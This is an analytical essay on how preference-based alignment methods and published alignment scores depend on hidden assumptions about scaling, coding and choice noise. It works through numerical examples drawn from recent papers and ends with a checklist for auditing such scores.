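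Gölz and colleagues left open what happens when the training data come from the language model's own distribution of answers. In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, a reply that shares an author with the original paper, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues (2026) show that the exponential loss comes from the mismatch between the data's distribution and the model's. For standard training with capped rewards, the distortion is about *βB*, up to logarithmic factors, in a representative range of limits on how far training can move the model. Here *B* bounds the logarithm of the ratio between the two distributions' probabilities for any answer. If the distributions match, the distortion is at most a constant multiple of *β*, which is the best possible order of growth.

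This is a good defence of standard training when people compare fresh answers from the model the developer is about to train, but a weaker one when the developer reuses comparisons of another model's answers. Both papers also judge methods by the average over all users, which can hide a badly served minority. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) examines whether the best guarantee can hold for many overlapping groups of users at once.

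### What puts everyone on one scale

Averaging utility across people requires comparing their utilities. Here that comparison comes from using the same *β* for everyone, which makes one unit of choice noise worth the same to each person.

Without that assumption, the same data can support the opposite conclusion. At *β* = 5, the two people who preferred b by 1 chose a 0.7% of the time. They would make the same choices if they preferred b by only 0.1 but were ten times as consistent, with a *β* of 50. In the pooled data, a would still win 38% of the time, and the fitted reward would still rank b first, but the average gap would be 0.02 in favour of a. Collecting more comparisons wouldn't help, because each person's choices depend only on the product of their *β* and their utilities.

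Rescaling each person's utilities independently does not change the fitted reward, since that depends only on what people choose, but it can change whether the reward serves people well or badly on average.

Some people judge more consistently than others. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a review of the statistics, describes models that give each annotator a separate *β*. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports that annotators who judged harmfulness less consistently also tended to rate content as less harmful, with a correlation of −0.65. In small samples, leaving out the least consistent annotators changed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Treating noise as a common unit gives these annotators less weight. That weight is roughly right if they were inconsistent because they cared less about harm, but too low if they were tired or found the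 scale confusing.

### The sign estimator

In *The Sign Estimator*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025) try to recover the order of average utilities from pooled comparisons. They first show how the standard fit treats people with different preferences. If each person's utility is a weighted sum of an answer's features, and the differences in features between compared answers follow a bell curve, the fitted weights are proportional to an average of people's own weights. Each person counts in that average in proportion to their average *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is their probability of choosing one answer over the other. People with strong preferences therefore count for much less than they would in a plain average, because *p*(1 − *p*) is 0.24 for a choice made 62% of the time but 0.007 for one made 99.3% of the time.

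The standard fit penalizes a reward function more heavily the more confidently it predicts the wrong choice. The sign estimator ignores confidence and picks the reward function that makes the fewest wrong predictions. This amounts to Kemeny's rule, applied to pooled comparisons instead of complete rankings.

Pooled comparisons recover the order of average utilities if people's utilities are spread symmetrically around the average, because the majority then always chooses the answer with the higher average utility. When two answers have the same average utility, symmetry makes the pooled choices split evenly, and raising one answer's average raises its share above half.

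Aouad and colleagues tested the method on simulated people modelled on real users, without assuming symmetry. Compared with the standard fit, it reduced the angle between the estimated and true average weights from 63° to 41°, and disagreement with the population's preferences from 12% to 8% of comparisons. If differences between answers pointed in random directions, those angles would produce disagreement on 35% and 23% of comparisons, so most of the simulated comparisons must have been easier than random ones.

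The symmetry assumption fails in the cases where pooling looks worst. In an example that Aouad and colleagues use against the standard fit, everyone values one option at 0, while 70% of people value another at 1 and 30% value it at a large negative number, say −10. The second option averages −2.3 but wins 51% of pooled choices, so the standard fit ranks it first. The sign estimator does too, because with only two options both methods follow the majority of pooled choices.

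The method also assumes that everyone's choices are equally noisy. Suppose three people's gaps between x and y are 3, 1 and −1 in units of their own choice noise. These are symmetric around 1, so x has the higher average. But if the third person is only a tenth as consistent as the others, their gap in the others' units is −10, and the average becomes −2. The estimator recovers only the order of the averages, or the direction of the average weights, and not their size. That order still depends on how large one person's utilities are relative to another's. (The method also gives everyone the same zero, but this doesn't affect how the averages rank.)

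Asking each person for more comparisons solves part of the problem. Halpern and colleagues describe results showing that, with one comparison per person, an analyst can't distinguish an indifferent population from one evenly split between strong opposing preferences. With two per person, and some conditions on the form of the utilities, the analyst can recover the whole distribution of preferences. But each person's preferences are still measured in units of the noise in their own choices.

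### Rewards calculated from features

The Borda result assumes that each answer can have its own reward. In practice, a reward function must also score answers nobody has compared, so it calculates the reward from an answer's features. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, study the simplest case, in which people's utilities and the fitted reward are weighted sums of the same features. They prove that fitting the reward with the Bradley-Terry loss, or many similar losses, can violate unanimity.

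A version of their example has three answers with two features each: a is (2, 1), b is (1, 1) and c is (0, 0). Two thirds of people give both features a weight of 1, so they rank the answers a, b, c. The others give the first feature a weight of −1 and ignore the second, so they rank them c, b, a. By symmetry, the fitted reward of b lies halfway between those of a and c, which happens only if the second feature gets a weight of zero. The first gets a weight of about 0.47.

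We now add a close copy of each of the three answers, which barely changes the balance between them, and place the copy of c at (−0.01, 0.02). Both groups prefer this copy to c, the first group because of the second feature and the other group because of the first feature. But the copy gets a lower reward than c, because the fit gives no weight to the feature that most people care about.

Ge and colleagues also show that these methods can fail to produce the majority's ranking even when the majorities form no cycle and some weighted sum of the features would produce it. Their proposed rule, *leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality*, meets both requirements. It uses only people's rankings, so it doesn't need a common unit of utility.

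A more flexible reward function doesn't solve the problem by itself. In *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) prove that a reward can still violate unanimity when it is a polynomial of any fixed degree or a small neural network. This is partly because answers that are far apart in their features, or that differ in a common direction, affect the fit more than others. Under further assumptions, they guarantee unanimity for weighted sums when the compared answers differ equally often in every direction and always by the same distance, but majority rankings can fail even then. In their setting, the voters are principles such as helpfulness and harmlessness, and unanimity is more common among these than among thousands of people.

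In these models, doubling one person's weights has no effect, since it doesn't change that person's ranking. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, show where such a change does matter. They consider an AI that chooses between two options in each case it meets after deployment, and they summarize all its choices in one *impact vector*:

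*ψ* = average over cases of (difference in features between the options) × (probability of choosing the first − ½).

If *θ* lists a person's weights, their expected gain compared with choosing at random is *θ* · *ψ*, the sum of the products of matching entries. The population's total gain is the dot product of *ψ* with the sum of everyone's *θ*. The set of achievable impact vectors is convex, so finding the AI with the highest total is a standard optimization problem.

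In that sum, a person with larger weights has more influence. Suppose the AI meets only one kind of case, and two people each prefer the first option by 1 while a third prefers the second by 3. The second option has the higher total. If we halve the third person's weights, the first option has the higher total, even though that person still has the same preferences.

Wojtowicz and colleagues also study two rules that use only the direction of people's preferences. Voting separately on each case picks the first option here, and following one person chosen at random picks it two thirds of the time. Neither result changes when anyone's weights are rescaled, so people can't gain by exaggerating. Under the sum, anyone on the losing side could get their way by reporting larger weights.

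### Keeping a collection of reward functions

A developer can fit several reward functions that disagree, instead of just one. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) give each function a share of the total weight. They call the collection *pairwise calibrated* if, for every pair of answers, the functions that rank the first answer higher have a share of the weight equal to the share of people who prefer it. If 60% of people prefer a to b, functions with 60% of the weight must rank a higher. How much higher doesn't matter, so multiplying any of the functions by a positive number has no effect. The method therefore only has to count the people who prefer each answer, without comparing how much different people gain or lose.

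They prove that a small collection is enough. The number of functions needed for an average squared error of *ε* is at most proportional to 1/*ε*, however many people there are, although finding a perfectly calibrated collection is computationally intractable in general. In tests on four datasets, collections of two to four functions matched the shares better than any single function that predicts one winner for each pair. This is a weak comparison, since a Bradley-Terry reward can also predict a 60–40 split.

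Calibration avoids the assumption of equal noise only if people's answers reliably show what they prefer. In the earlier example with *β* = 5, 60% of people preferred a, but only 38% of the choices were for a. A collection calibrated to those choices would underweight the people who preferred a, because their preferences were weaker or their choices noisier.

The developer also has to decide how to use the collection of functions. They could train a model on each function and, for every request, pick a model at random with probability proportional to its function's weight. This resembles following a randomly chosen person and gives each view influence in proportion to its share. They could also show users several answers or let them choose a model. If the developer needs a single answer for everyone, they must add a rule for combining the functions, which again requires deciding how to weigh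 people's preferences against each other.

A collection can match people's preferences on every pair and still misrepresent their favourites. Suppose half of a population ranks three answers a, b, c and the other half ranks them c, b, a. Every pair splits evenly, and b is nobody's favourite. If instead half rank them b, a, c and half rank them c, a, b, every pair still splits evenly, but b is the favourite of half the population. A perfectly calibrated collection could represent either population, and only questions about three answers at once would distinguish them.

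## Checking a published alignment score for hidden assumptions

Published alignment scores seldom come with a list of their assumptions. A reader can find most of these assumptions by changing the inputs and recalculating the score, often using only the published tables.

1. Rescale each party's numbers separately. Multiply one party's numbers by ten, or halve them if the formula accepts only a limited range, and then try adding a constant. If the score changes, it needs a shared unit or zero. When the parties are a person and an AI, or two people, that is an interpersonal comparison.
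2. Drop one option and list another twice. If the score changes, whoever wrote the list also set the weights.
3. Change the coding of answers, for example by moving "neutral" closer to "agree". If the score changes, it depends partly on numbers that the analyst attached to words.
4. Change the assumed choice noise. Suppose that one party is twice as consistent, or run the model at half the temperature. If the score changes, it treats consistency as strength of preference.
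5. Replace the average over people with the distribution. If very different distributions have the same average, the average contains a judgement about whose agreement matters.

A change in the score matters most when it also changes which of two AIs does better.

### What a model professes and what it chooses

Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025), in *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, tested whether language models act on the values they profess. They asked seven models about 56 values, such as honesty and social power, in 132 scenarios that combined 12 countries with 11 topics. The models rated each value on a scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". In a separate task, they chose between an action that expressed the value and one that went against it. Shen and colleagues averaged the answers over eight wordings of each prompt, put both averages on a common scale, and calculated

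distance = |stated value − chosen action|.

GPT-4o-mini's distances were small for most values but large for a few, such as "independent" and "choosing own goals".

The formula equates a model's rating of a value with the share of prompts in which it picks the matching action. It doesn't compare two parties, because both numbers come from the same model. If the ratings have four steps, coded 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, a model that always answers "agree" and always picks the matching action has a distance of 1/3, even though it is perfectly consistent. If it answers "strongly agree" about another value and picks the matching action in six prompts out of eight, that distance is 1/4. Coding "agree" as 0.8 would lower the first distance to 0.2, making it the smaller of the two.

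The share of matching choices also depends on the temperature, which was 0.2 throughout. Shen and colleagues repeated some prompts ten times at that temperature and found less than 5% variation, but this doesn't show how noisier choices at a higher temperature would affect the distances.

Their other main measure, the alignment rate, avoids the spacing problem by reducing every answer to "agree" or "disagree". It is an F1 score, which here means

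2*B* / (2*B* + *M*),

where *B* is the number of cases in which both the statement and the action are "disagree", and *M* is the number of mismatches. Cases in which both are "agree" don't count. Counting those instead of the "disagree" cases gives very different results. The third column below estimates them from the published rates and mismatches.

| Model | Published rate | Rate with "agree" counted instead | Share of cases that match |
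|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.56 | 0.91 | 84.5% |
| GPT-4o | 0.49 | 0.92 | 85.8% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.18 | 0.89 | 80.8% |

With the published coding, GPT-4o-mini does best and scores three times as high as GPT-3.5-turbo. With the other coding, all three models score about the same, with GPT-4o slightly ahead. The published coding is still useful because it shows a difference that the overall share of matches does not show. When GPT-4o-mini says it disagrees with a value, it acts accordingly about half the time, while GPT-3.5-turbo does so about a tenth of the time. Shen and colleagues disclose their coding and explain that the scores are low partly because "disagree" is rare. Anyone quoting the score should add that it measures how well models' actions match their stated disagreement with a value.

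The alignment rate uses only choices, so it discards all information about strength of preference. A model that barely agrees with a value counts the same as one that strongly agrees, and a tiny shift across the midpoint turns a match into a mismatch.

### When silence counts as neutrality

Models often give advice in their own words instead of picking from two actions. Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026), in *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, collected 4,941 dilemmas and asked models whether good advice should encourage, discourage or stay neutral on each of ten broad values. The models then wrote advice, either directly or after reasoning in steps, and another language model judged how the advice treated each value. Rakshit and colleagues coded "encourage" as +1, "neutral" as 0 and "discourage" as −1, and counted any value the advice never mentioned as neutral. The distance between a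 model's stated labels and those given to its advice is the sum of the ten absolute differences divided by 20, the largest possible sum.

GPT-4o's average distance was 0.1685 when it answered directly and 0.1785 when it reasoned first. The difference equals one extra step, such as from "encourage" to "neutral", for every five dilemmas. The alignment rate, which compares labels without assigning them numbers, also got worse with reasoning, falling from 0.451 to 0.422, so the direction of the result doesn't depend on how the numbers are spaced. On a sample of 500 dilemmas, reasoning also lowered the rate for two of the three other models and raised it for Gemini 3 Flash.

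Counting silence as neutral is more questionable. If a model says it wants to encourage all ten values, advice that promotes five and doesn't mention the rest has a distance of 5/20, or 0.25. Advice that promotes eight and discourages two has a distance of 4/20, or 0.2. The second piece of advice gets the better score even though it contradicts two of the model's stated values. Leaving out unmentioned values would reverse this, and so would coding "neutral" as any number above 0.2 instead of 0.

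Good advice about a noisy neighbour may not need to mention tradition or achievement. In another part of their analysis, Rakshit and colleagues do count unmentioned values separately, and they find that GPT-4o often considers stimulation, power and achievement in its reasoning but leaves them out of its advice. Some of the measured gap may therefore come from omitting values, which is less worrying than contradicting them.

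### Comparing a model's survey answers with the public's

The spacing of answers also matters when researchers compare a model's survey answers with a population's. For ordered answers, they can use the *earth mover's distance*, the least work needed to turn one distribution of answers into the other, where moving a share of the answers further takes more work. OpinionQA, a benchmark from 2023, used this distance with equally spaced answers.

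Suppose a survey asks how important some policy is, and two models answer many times.

| Answer | Public | Model M | Model N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 10% | 0% | 40% |
| A little | 20% | 10% | 0% |
| Fairly | 40% | 40% | 30% |
| Very | 30% | 50% | 30% |

For each boundary between neighbouring answers, we can measure how far the model's share of answers below it differs from the public's. These differences are 10, 20 and 20 percentage points for M, and 30, 10 and 0 for N. The distance is their average, weighted by the width of each step. With equal steps, it is 0.17 for M and 0.13 for N, so N is closer to the public. If the step from "not at all" to "a little" is twice as wide as the others, the distances become 0.15 and 0.18, and M is closer.

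If one model differs from the public by no more than the other does at every boundary between answers, it is at least as close to the public overall, whatever the spacing between answers. If each model is closer at some boundary, either can come out closer overall, depending on the spacing. A reader can check which case applies from the published percentages, without deciding how far "a little" is from "fairly".

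Another way to avoid assuming a spacing between the answers is to ignore their order and take half the sum of the absolute differences between the percentages. This gives 0.20 for M and 0.30 for N, so M is closer. But the measure treats "very" in place of "not at all" as no worse than "very" in place of "fairly", so it discards much of the information in a survey with ordered answers.

The public's answers vary because people disagree, while a model's answers vary partly because of its temperature. If M answers with a single letter, halving the temperature squares each answer's share before the shares are scaled back to 100%, which raises M's distance with equal steps from 0.17 to 0.22. Even a model that matches the public's percentages on every question may combine answers in ways that no person does.

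### Goals weighted by how much each agent cares

Kierans, Ghosh and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Misalignment Between Agents*, score whole populations of people and AIs. Each agent has one goal in each problem area, and a weight from 0 to 1 for how much it cares about that area. The misalignment of two agents in an area is

conflict × √(*w*₁*w*₂),

where *conflict* is the probability that their goals are incompatible and *w*₁ and *w*₂ are their weights. The overall score averages this over all pairs of agents and all areas.

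In simulations where all the weights were 1 and all the goals were mutually exclusive, the score approached (*k* − 1)/*k* for *k* equally common goals, because two agents drawn from a large population share a goal with probability 1/*k* and otherwise conflict. With three such goals, the score is about 0.67. Splitting one of them into two equally common, incompatible versions raises it to about 0.72. The score therefore depends on how finely the analyst describes people's goals.

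Kierans and colleagues illustrate the weights with a customer, a retailer and the retailer's recommender system. For groceries, the weights are 0.8, 0.9 and 1, and the conflict between each pair is 0.1. For household goods, where the customer wants to avoid impulse buying, the weights are 0.6, 0.7 and 1. The conflict is 0.5 between customer and retailer, 0.9 between customer and recommender, and 0.3 between retailer and recommender. These numbers give misalignment scores of 0.09 for groceries, 0.42 for household goods and 0.26 overall.

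Halving both of the customer's weights lowers the overall score to 0.20, even though the customer still wants the same things and still cares a third more about groceries than about household goods. The score therefore depends on whether the customer's 0.6 and the retailer's 0.7 are on the same scale. Stuff (2025) acknowledges that the work "assumes we can compare what humans want with what AI wants".

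The paper considered making each agent's weights add up to 1, which would have removed the common scale, but rejected this because the score then depended mostly on the number of problem areas. This seems to happen because the formula then divides by the number of areas twice. With *m* areas, a typical weight is 1/*m*, and averaging over the areas divides by *m* again. Adding up the areas instead of averaging them fixes this. The shopping example then scores 0.31, and multiplying all of one agent's weights by a positive number does not change the score. The new formula assumes that every agent has the same total concern to divide among the areas, which is hard to defend if the areas cover most of what matters to one agent and almost nothing that matters to another.

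The score from either formula depends on which areas are listed. In a driving example, Kierans and colleagues use eight kinds of traffic event. They take the car's weights from a simulator's penalties and estimate the pedestrian's. If one car and one pedestrian are in complete conflict over all eight events, the original formula gives a score of only 0.21. If hitting a pedestrian is the only event on the list, it gives 0.70. The first score is lower because it averages this conflict with seven others that have low weights, such as running a stop sign.

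Separate scores for each pair of agents are more informative than the average. In the shopping example, misalignment is 0.39 between the customer and the recommender, 0.20 between the customer and the retailer, and 0.17 between the retailer and the recommender. Someone who wants to know whether the AI serves the customer needs the 0.39 figure. In a larger population, the average would include many pairs of people, so average misalignment could be high because people disagree with each other, whatever the AI does.

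### Average changes in preference along a path

*Measuring Value Alignment* (Barez and Torr, 2023) scores a rule governing an AI's behaviour, called a norm, by whether it leads to states that people prefer. Each step from one state to the next gets a number from −1 to 1 for how much better or worse the new state is for a given person and value. The norm's score averages these numbers over the steps in each path, then over all the paths the norm allows. It can also be averaged over values and people.

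In Barez and Torr's example, the rule "always drive slowly" keeps a car in a safe state, so nothing changes and the rule scores 0 for safety. Under the rule "drive fast when it is safe to do so", the car may go from "safe" to "unsafe", a change of −0.2, and then to "accident", a change of −0.4. Over four possible paths, this second rule scores about −0.22. The example treats a move to a worse state as negative, although the written definition has the opposite sign. Barez and Torr do not test the formula on data.

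Rescaling one person's numbers can change the ranking of rules, as it can with other sums of raw utilities. Suppose a faster rule scores 0.2 higher than a slower one for a commuter and 0.3 lower for a pedestrian. The slower rule's average is then 0.05 higher. If we halve the pedestrian's numbers, the faster rule's average is 0.025 higher. Limiting everyone's numbers to between −1 and 1 doesn't prevent this, because the original and halved numbers both stay within the limits. Barez and Torr acknowledge that the method of combining people's preferences can strongly affect the result.

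The score also depends on the number of steps in a path. A path from "safe" to "unsafe" to "accident" averages −0.3. If the car then stays in the "accident" state for ten more steps, nothing further changes, but the average rises to −0.05, which makes an equally bad crash look nearly harmless. Adding up the changes instead of averaging them would avoid this, as would scoring how good each state is rather than the change.

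The formula also treats all paths as equally likely, even though the example includes transition probabilities. A duplicated path therefore counts twice, as a duplicated option does. Barez and Torr present equal likelihood as a simplification. Weighting each path by its probability would remove the problem where those probabilities are known.

### Distances between moral cases

Some philosophers avoid utility numbers by measuring how similar situations are. Peter Gärdenfors's psychological theory of *conceptual spaces* represents concepts as regions in a space where similar things lie close together. Martin Peterson applied this theory to ethics. In his version, each moral principle has a typical case, and a new situation falls under the principle whose typical case is nearest. Verheyen and Peterson (2020), in *Can we Use Conceptual Spaces to Model Moral Principles?*, used similarity judgments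 from 475 students and report that moral principles can be represented as regions in such a space.

Multiplying every distance by ten doesn't change which typical case is nearest, and neither does listing a typical case twice. Stretching only one dimension can change it. Suppose a situation differs from one typical case by 2 units of risk and from another by 3 units of fairness. The first case is nearer, but the second becomes nearer if differences in risk count double. People may implicitly give risk and fairness different weights when they judge how similar two situations are. This is one way to understand the objection, which Verheyen and Peterson attribute to Kristin Shrader-Frechette and Gert-Jan Lokhorst, that such judgments are underspecified and subjective. If an analyst averages people's ratings, those who use more of the rating scale have more influence.

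An agreement score based on this approach could measure how often an AI and a person place situations under the same principle, without a common unit of utility. It would show whether they classify situations alike, but not whether they want the same outcome or how much they want it. Two very similar situations can still call for opposite actions, such as giving a drug to a patient who needs it and withholding it from one who is allergic to it.

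### When a share of voters can stand for a strength of preference

Mazeika and colleagues, who fitted utilities to language models' choices, also trained a model to match a simulated citizen assembly. For each question about which of two outcomes is better, Llama 3.3 70B played six citizens with profiles drawn from US census data, and each citizen cast one vote. They assigned each citizen to one of the two main US parties at random. The researchers then trained Llama 3.1 8B to choose each outcome with a probability equal to its share of the votes. If *p* is the share for the first outcome and *P* is the model's probability of choosing it, training minimizes

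−*p* ln *P* − (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *P*),

which is lowest when *P* = *p*. On 2,550 test questions, the model's agreement with the assembly's majority rose from 73.2% to 90.6%.

Rescaling a citizen's utilities has no effect here because it doesn't change their vote, and everyone gets one vote however much they care. The problem arises when someone fits utilities to the trained model. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a 4–2 vote becomes a utility gap of ln 2 (0.69), and a 5–1 vote becomes a gap of ln 5 (1.61). The second gap is more than twice as large, even if the five voters hardly care and the four care a great deal. A unanimous vote gives no finite gap, even if all six voters have only a faint preference.

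A share of voters can stand for an average strength of preference under fairly strict conditions. People's utility gaps between the two outcomes must be in a common unit, and they must vary around their average in the same way for every question. Suppose the gaps follow a bell curve with an average of 1. About 84% of people prefer the first outcome if the standard deviation is 1, but only about 60% do if it is 4, even though the average preference is equally strong. When the spread differs between questions, you can't tell from vote shares which average preference is stronger.

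These conditions might roughly hold for a set of similar questions, such as how to divide a fixed budget between local services. They are much less plausible if the assembly's questions range from small gifts to global disasters, as the example outcomes in Mazeika and colleagues' paper do.

The small number of votes adds further uncertainty. If 60% of the population prefers an outcome, six randomly chosen voters will reject it 18% of the time and tie 28% of the time. Training on more than 10,000 questions may smooth out some of these errors. But it can't correct for any systematic difference between real citizens and Llama's imitation of them, and the 90.6% measures agreement only with the imitation.

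If a model's answers are meant to reflect the range of opinion, the vote share is the right target, and nobody needs to know how strongly the voters feel. A developer who wants to give an AI a utility function to maximize needs evidence about the strength of each person's preferences and a rule for weighing them against each other.

### Which assumptions need only be disclosed

The table lists the main assumption that each check reveals. A dash means that the check has no direct effect on the formula.

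| Score | Shared scale | List | Coding | Choice noise | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value-action distance, chosen actions | Ratings and shares of choices | Values and scenarios | Spacing of ratings | Changes shares of choices | Over scenarios |
| Alignment rate, chosen actions | – | Values and scenarios | Whether "agree" or "disagree" counts | Matters near the midpoint | Over scenarios |
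| Value-action distance, written advice | Stated and written labels | Values and dilemmas | Position of "neutral"; silence | Can change the advice | Over dilemmas |
| Survey distance | Answers mean the same to everyone | Questions | Spacing of answers | Changes the model's distribution | Over people and questions |
| Weighted misalignment | Agents' weights | Areas and goals | Size of each conflict | – | Over pairs and areas |
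| Average preference change | People's preference changes | Steps and paths | Size of each change | – | Over people, values and paths |
| Distance between moral cases | People's similarity ratings, if averaged | Typical cases | What "similar" means | – | Over people, if ratings are averaged |
| Assembly vote share | – | Pairs of outcomes | – | Treated as strength if utilities are fitted | One vote each |

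Some of these assumptions are reasonable. When a model uses the words "encourage" and "discourage" both to state its values and to give advice, it makes sense to give each word the same number in both places. Giving every citizen one vote is a familiar standard of fairness for a public service. Few people would object to a regulator giving more weight to a pedestrian's wish not to be hit than to a passenger's wish to arrive on time, even though this is an interpersonal comparison. In these cases, it is enough to state the assumption and publish the data so that readers who disagree can recalculate the score.

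When an equally plausible choice would reverse the result, the developer should do more than disclose the choice it made. If model M is closer to the public with one spacing of answers and model N is closer with another, and nothing supports either spacing, the developer should publish both results and not call either model better aligned.
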